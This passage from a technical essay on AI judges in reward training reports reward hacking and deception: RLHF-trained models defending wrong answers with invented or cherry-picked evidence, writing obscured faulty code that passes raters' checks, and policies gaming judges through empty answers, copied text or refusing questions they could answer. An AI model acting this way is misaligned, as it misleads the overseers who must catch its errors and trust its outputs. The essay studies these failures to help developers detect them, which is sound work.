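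### Gaming people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) also tested what happens when training rewards answers for winning approval, in this case from humans, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The tasks were QuALITY, which asks questions about long passages, and APPS, a set of programming problems. The researchers then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and compared their verdicts with the known answers.

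After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task (QuALITY) and by 18.3 points on the programming task (APPS). On the reading task, the trained model defended wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. On the programming task, it wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the tests people tried.

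QuALITY is close to a test of groundedness, because the passage determines the correct answer. Having the source evidently doesn't protect raters who lack the time to read it properly. More time might reduce the effect, but a training team that needs thousands of verdicts has a strong reason to give raters less.

As with GopherCite, the policy trained on an automatic reward that stood in for human approval, not on live verdicts from these people. The errors could therefore have come from the automatic reward as well as from the people. The practical result for a developer is the same either way, because the final answers misled the people who were supposed to catch the errors.

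The experiment also fits a finding by Hosking and colleagues, who did not train a model. Crowd workers in their study noticed fewer errors in answers with an authoritative tone. This is a weakness in the raters, and the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues shows that a policy became more misleading when it was trained to win approval.

### Speed and visibility

A policy trained against an AI judge gets many chances to find the judge's mistakes. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, a pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it counted as exploited, and a run of 300 steps produced 76,800 answers. People can't supply verdicts at that rate, but a reward model trained on their verdicts can, so this difference largely disappears when developers use one.

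No experiment described here trained the same policy against both live human raters and an AI judge, so there is no fair estimate of how much longer a policy would take to game people. Live raters could stop rewarding a trick, but only if they noticed it, whereas a fixed reward model keeps rewarding the trick until developers retrain the model.

The shortcuts differ more clearly in how easy they are to see:

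| Shortcut | What it exploits | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A lone bracket or an empty opening | An AI judge's acceptance of empty answers | Reading a few answers |
| Copied sentences | A reward for support from the source | Measuring overlap with the source |
| True but irrelevant claims | A reward for supported claims | Labelling relevance separately |
| Refusing known answers | A high price for errors | Asking questions the policy could answer before training |
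| Persuasive wrong answers | Raters' limited time and attention | Comparing verdicts with known answers |

The absurd failures of AI judges are alarming but easy to catch, because anyone who reads a page of output will notice that a policy has started answering with brackets. Persuasive errors are much harder to find because the people best placed to report them believed them. If more raters were added with the same time limit, most of them would approve the errors too.

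If an AI judge and a human reader both favour confident, detailed answers, neither will catch a policy that confidently invents details.

A persona-prompted judge has no obvious protection against any of this. A policy can learn to exploit a judge prompted as a "careful historian" just as it can any other fixed evaluator. In a historical task, it would probably produce text that sounds scholarly, with hedges, dates and references in the expected places, which would be harder to spot than a lone bracket.

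## Checking the evaluator against people and detecting drift

The only way to find out how often an AI judge is wrong is to compare its verdicts with people's. Developers should do this before training, on answers from the policy that the judge will score. The check has five steps:

1. Draw a sample with equal numbers of claims that the judge accepted and rejected.
2. Have two people label each claim without seeing the judge's verdict.
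3. Have a third person settle the claims on which they disagree.
4. Calculate how often the judge was right about the claims it accepted and, separately, about those it rejected.
5. Decide whether those two rates are good enough for the judge to set the reward.

The sample needs equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims because a random sample can contain too few of one kind. If a judge accepts 95% of claims, a random sample of 300 will include only about 15 rejections, which is not enough to estimate how often its rejections are wrong.

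### A human audit of VeriScore

Amatya and colleagues took most of these steps to check VeriScore. They sampled 300 claims, 50 from each of six models, balanced across VeriScore's verdicts and the automatic relevance labels. They used at most one claim from any response, so no single bad answer could dominate the sample.

Two of the researchers labelled the claims independently. For each claim, they saw the prompt, the sentence it came from, the neighbouring sentences and up to ten search results. They had to judge whether those results supported the claim, without using their own knowledge or searching further. Both decided that 24 of the 300 weren't claims, so the extractor had made an error in those cases before VeriScore gave a verdict.

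For the comparison, the researchers counted "Cannot tell from evidence" as unsupported, as VeriScore does:

| Comparison | Claims | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator and VeriScore | 261 | 80% | 0.58 |
| Second annotator and VeriScore | 289 | 75% | 0.49 |
| The two annotators | 261 | 78% | 0.50 |
| The annotators' shared label and VeriScore | 203 | 84% | 0.65 |

In the first three rows, VeriScore agrees with each annotator about as well as the two annotators agree with each other. The last row shows higher agreement, but it is a less fair comparison because it leaves out the 58 claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

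Most of VeriScore's mistakes were rejections of claims that the search results supported. On the 203 claims that both annotators labeled the same way, it was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. These figures imply that it accepted about 122 claims and was wrong on about four of them. It rejected about 81, and both annotators had found full support for about 28 of those. A developer who saw only the overall agreement of 84% would miss this imbalance.

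Amatya and colleagues left the 58 disputed claims out of the calculation instead of having a third person settle them. Including them might well have lowered both rates, since a claim that two careful readers disagree on is likely to be hard for a judge too.

The rates also depend on the evidence the verifier uses. When the same verifier worked from Wikipedia passages, the annotators confirmed 76% of its acceptances and 78% of its rejections. A developer who changes the search tool therefore has to validate the judge again, even if the model and prompt stay the same.

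### Correcting the judge's score

The two rates make it possible to estimate how many claims are really supported. VeriScore gave the untrained model's biographies a precision of 35.1%. If it accepts 35.1% of claims, 97% of those are supported, and so are 35% of the rest:

0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35 = 0.57

The estimate is 57%, far above the original score. The same arithmetic shows what would happen to 100 claims:

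| | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 34 | 1 |
| Judge rejects | 23 | 42 |

On these figures, the judge's verdicts look fairly accurate, but it rejects 23 of the 57 supported claims, or about two in five, along with 42 of the 43 unsupported ones.

This example illustrates the method and shouldn't be read as a measurement of the model. The rates come from claims on which both annotators agreed, drawn from six models' biographies and responses to general instructions, so they may not hold for one model's biographies. They may hold even less well for another policy, whose claims could be easier or harder to check. The 35.1% is also an average over responses, so a short biography counts as much as a long one. VeriScore accepted about 43% of all the claims taken together, which would make the corrected share 62%.

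Small samples add further uncertainty. The 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n claims is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the 65% rate, measured on about 81 claims, this gives 10 percentage points either way. That alone would allow the corrected share to be anywhere from about 50% to 63%. Here is how the margins shrink with more labels, if the true rates are 97% and 65%:

| Claims labelled per verdict | Margin on the 97% | Margin on the 65% | Margin on the corrected share |
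|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±4.7 | ±13.2 | ±8.7 |
| 100 | ±3.3 | ±9.3 | ±6.2 |
| 200 | ±2.4 | ±6.6 | ±4.4 |
| 400 | ±1.7 | ±4.7 | ±3.1 |
| 1,000 | ±1.1 | ±3.0 | ±2.0 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. Nearly all the uncertainty in the corrected share comes from the rejected claims, so after a balanced first round, a developer in this position should label only rejected claims.

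This kind of correction fixes only the average, so it works for a published score but not for a reward. Training uses the individual verdicts, and the correction can't identify the 23 supported claims that the judge rejected.

### Deciding whether the judge may set the reward

The acceptable error rate depends on the use, so developers should set their limits before they see the results. A judge like the one in the example would rarely reward a fabrication, but a policy trained on its verdicts could learn to leave out well-supported claims, as policies did under the strict judges in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. I would reward the claims such a judge accepts, but run a second check on its rejections before they lower the policy's reward.

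As with the FACTS Grounding prompts, overall accuracy is a poor basis for the decision. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges that apply a checklist and fail an output if it misses any item. One checklist passed only 5.6% of correct security reports but caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set with nine flawed reports out of ten, but 52% on a balanced set, barely better than guessing. Developers often build test sets by planting errors, so they can easily end up with mostly flawed outputs.

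If the judge fails the check, it usually makes sense to change its instructions first. In the same experiments, judges using hand-written checklists passed about 96% of correct reports, while those using model-written checklists passed about 4%, because the model had added requirements that weren't part of the task. Replacing the judge with another model changed these figures by only a few percentage points. However, all the judges were Claude models, so judges from different companies might differ more.

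A few dozen human labels can considerably improve an AI judge's instructions. Asgari and colleagues also tried a checklist of ten general faithfulness rules on answers from RAGTruth, and it passed 42.9% of the answers that people had judged faithful. They then had a model revise the rules using 48 other answers and their human labels. The new checklist passed 71.4% of the faithful answers and still caught 89.3% of the hallucinated ones, down from 91.1%. The annotators had accepted the light inference needed to draw an answer from several passages, but the original rules had forbidden it.

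Labels used to improve a judge can't also test it. On another dataset, a later revision of the judge lowered the share of consistent summaries that passed from 78.4% to 58.8%. A safeguard accepted the revision because it compared results on the examples used to improve the judge, where only one fewer consistent summary passed.

### Using disagreement to direct expert time

Experts can't label every claim, so developers need a way to choose the cases where their time will help most. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* chose them by finding remarks that divided six models from different companies. The models labelled 6,595 tutor remarks with an early codebook, and the researchers measured how widely their labels were spread:

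disagreement = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of models that chose a given label, the sum runs over the labels chosen, and n is the number of models. The result is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they all choose different labels. Groundedness has only two labels, "supported" and "not supported", so six judges can't reach 1. They would score 0.25 if they split five to one and 0.39 if they split three to three, so ranking claims by score still puts the most disputed ones first.

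Averaging the scores by label shows which parts of the codebook cause trouble. A team judging groundedness could average them by kind of claim instead. If the judges keep disagreeing about claims that something was "first", the standard probably needs a rule for such claims.

The researchers tried several approaches. They had the experts label disputed remarks and explain their choices without seeing the models' predictions, review a model's proposed changes to the codebook, or answer a model's questions about unclear rules.

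| What the experts did | Time per expert | Accuracy with the revised codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; a model revised the codebook alone | None | 53.1% |
| Reviewed proposed changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Answered questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Labelled and explained disputed remarks | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |

Accuracy was 53.4% with the unrevised codebook, so having experts approve a model's edits made almost no difference. A model can detect that a rule is ambiguous, but its edit is only a guess at which reading the experts want, and a plausible guess is easy to approve. Labelling real cases made the experts choose a reading themselves.

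The improvement was largest where the models had disagreed most. The F1 score rose from 0.295 to 0.568 for the ten labels with the highest disagreement, and from 0.660 to 0.727 for the ten with the lowest. But the study covers only one project and two experts. The experts also never explained randomly chosen remarks, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing disputed cases and how much from the explanations.

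Sorting claims by disagreement can't find errors that all the judges share. Suppose six judges agree on 80% of claims and are wrong about 5% of those. Four claims in every 100 then have a wrong verdict that the sorting won't send to an expert. Developers should reserve part of the experts' time for a random sample of unanimous verdicts. They also shouldn't use the disputed cases to estimate a judge's error rates, because the method selects cases that are harder than usual.

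### Four sources of drift

A judge that passes these checks can become unreliable later. To notice this, developers can keep an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with settled human labels that the judge scores again at intervals. If they also store the evidence that the judge used, the anchor set helps to separate four kinds of drift:

| What changes | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' norms | People label old claims differently | Hidden repeats and dated guidelines |
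| The judge | It scores the anchors differently on the same evidence | A pinned version, with an audit before any switch |
| Search results | Anchor verdicts change only when the judge searches again | Stored evidence |
| The policy's outputs | The judge agrees less with people on new outputs, while anchor verdicts stay the same | Fresh human labels on current outputs |

People's norms can change while they work, as in EvalGen, an earlier study cited by Asgari and colleagues, where users changed their criteria as they graded. In the tutoring project in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, the two experts revised their codebook for six months but didn't go back to remarks they had already agreed on, so the final reference labels may reflect several stages of their thinking. A judge that followed the latest rules perfectly could still disagree with some of the early labels.

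Developers can measure rater drift by slipping previously labeled claims into each new batch without telling the raters. If the labels change although the guidelines haven't, the raters need to go over the rules together. If the developers changed a rule on purpose, somebody has to relabel the affected anchors, or the judge will appear to drift when it follows the new rule.

### When the judge changes

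A new version of an AI judge can be either stricter or more lenient than the old one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of several models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the larger of two samples.

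The newer version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It could no longer turn the defects it found into a useful score, and a developer who read a few of its comments would have missed the problem. The same version still distinguished good work from bad on code reviews, so developers need to test a judge on the kind of text it will score.

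An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of the proposals much lower and the strongest third higher, so the average moved very little. This may be an improvement, since the new version separated good proposals from bad ones more clearly. But switching versions in the middle of training would still change the policy's reward.

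Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on anchors before a new judge scores anything that matters:

1. If one score accounts for more than half of the results, or the judge barely separates good anchors from flawed ones, don't use it.
2. If the order of the anchors changes more than it does when the same version scores them twice, keep the old judge or score everything again with the new one.
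3. If the order holds but more than 10% of the anchors cross the pass mark, adjust the new scores to match the old scale.

They chose these thresholds after seeing some of their data, so a team should treat them as a starting point. The adjustment in the third step also only partly fixes the problem. It reduced the share of proposals on which the two GPT versions disagreed about a pass from 33% to 19%.

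Pinning a version (always calling the same dated release) prevents some of these surprises. But Zhang and Yang caution that pinning a release on a company's servers doesn't guarantee that the model's weights stay the same. Companies also retire old versions. When Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME, the original paper's judge was no longer available, so they had to use a later one. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) concludes that researchers have to keep revalidating their judges because nobody can guarantee access to a given version. An open model whose weights the developer has saved is the safest choice for a long training run.

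The judge's instructions can also drift if a model repeatedly revises them. Asgari and colleagues started with a checklist tuned on human labels, which passed 71.4% of faithful answers. They asked Claude Opus to review it for ambiguity and gaps without showing it any labels. After one round, the checklist passed only 46.4%. Claude had restored a strict check on minor details, which the labels had shown to be unwanted. When Claude could only delete or merge checks, the checklist still passed 69.6% after two rounds. Developers should therefore protect any rule that came from human labels and test each revision on labelled examples before using it.

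### How often to check the anchors

A monitor that rescores only a few anchors is likely to miss a subtle change in the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a stream of outputs in which the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash without warning. On summaries, the average accuracy score rose by only 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, but about 16% of individual scores changed. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 outputs, the monitor detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five outputs, it detected the switch in 50 of 60 runs on summaries and all 60 on a second dataset of assistant answers.

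Checking more often raises the risk of a false alarm, because each check adds a small chance of one. A common practice is to run a statistical test after every new result and raise an alarm if the change is significant at the 5% level. In Li's simulations, this practice raised an alarm in 75% of the assistant-answer runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies it by a factor that is above 1 if the gap between the judge and the human label has moved in the predicted direction, and below 1 if it has moved the other way. If the judge hasn't changed, the factors average 1, so the chance of a false alarm, in which the stake ever reaches 100, is at most 1%, however often anyone checks. For the assistant answers, Li ran ten of these series, one for each direction of change in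 each of five qualities. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 10%, and the measured rate was 3%.

A training team that checks its anchors only at planned points can simply use a stricter significance threshold for each check. With ten planned checks at the 0.5% level, the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%.

### When the evidence changes

A judge that searches the web can change its verdict because a page has appeared, disappeared or moved down the results, even if the model and prompt are the same. Developers can check for this by having the judge score the anchors twice, once with the stored evidence and once with a new search.

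Some variation between runs is normal, and it can be as large as the effect a developer hopes to measure. When Amatya and colleagues used SAFE's procedure to score the same model twice on 64 prompts, its F1 score differed by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from about −2 to +5. Their first estimate of FactAlign's gain, 2.7 points, was therefore within the noise. They then scored the trained and untrained models together, with the same judge and the same state of the search tool. The gain was still 2.7 points, but the confidence interval narrowed to between 1.3 and 4.2.

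They also repeated the comparison with a fixed index of Wikipedia from December 2021 and measured a gain of 3.1 points. A fixed index suits training because the evaluator checks every answer against the same evidence throughout. The index goes out of date, though, so a policy that writes about recent events needs a newer one from time to time. At each change, the developer should score the anchors with both the old and new indexes and check by hand the claims whose verdicts differ.

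### Why anchors can't detect a changing policy

An anchor verdict depends only on the anchor, its evidence and the judge, not on what the policy writes. Li relies on this because any change in the anchor scores must then come from the judge. But it also means the anchors can't show whether the judge still works on what the policy writes now.

*PromptOps* (2026) calls this problem "judge drift", but the judge stays the same and loses agreement with people because the cases it sees have changed. The cases change in ordinary use because users change, and in training because of the reward itself.

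This can happen even if the policy never games the reward. Suppose 90 of a policy's 100 unsupported claims are plain fabrications and ten are subtle overstatements, and the judge catches 90% of the fabrications and 30% of the overstatements. It catches 84 of the 100 claims, and the same share of an anchor set with the same mix. Training then removes 80 of the fabrications, because the judge usually penalises them, but leaves the overstatements. The judge now catches only 12 of the 20 remaining unsupported claims, or 60%, although it still catches 84% of those in the anchor set.

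A policy that learns to copy or pad its answers moves even further from the outputs on which developers checked the judge. Li's monitor for the system's own quality might not detect this, because it relies on the judge's scores, which rise when a policy learns to fool the judge.

Only fresh human labels can reveal this kind of drift. At several points during training, developers should draw a new balanced sample from the policy's latest outputs and repeat the original check. If the judge's accuracy on the claims it accepts has fallen from 97% to 87%, a sample of 100 accepted claims will contain about 13 mistakes instead of three, which is hard to miss. Two people who each check 100 accepted and 100 rejected claims, at three minutes per claim, would need 20 hours in total. At the $25 an hour that RAGTruth's annotators earned, that costs $500, plus the time to settle disputes.

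If the judge has become worse, training should stop until developers have corrected it. *PromptOps* warns that a prompt revision that fixes new failures can break cases the judge used to handle well. The corrected judge therefore has to pass tests on both the old anchors and the new claims, and developers should then add some of the new claims to the anchor set.
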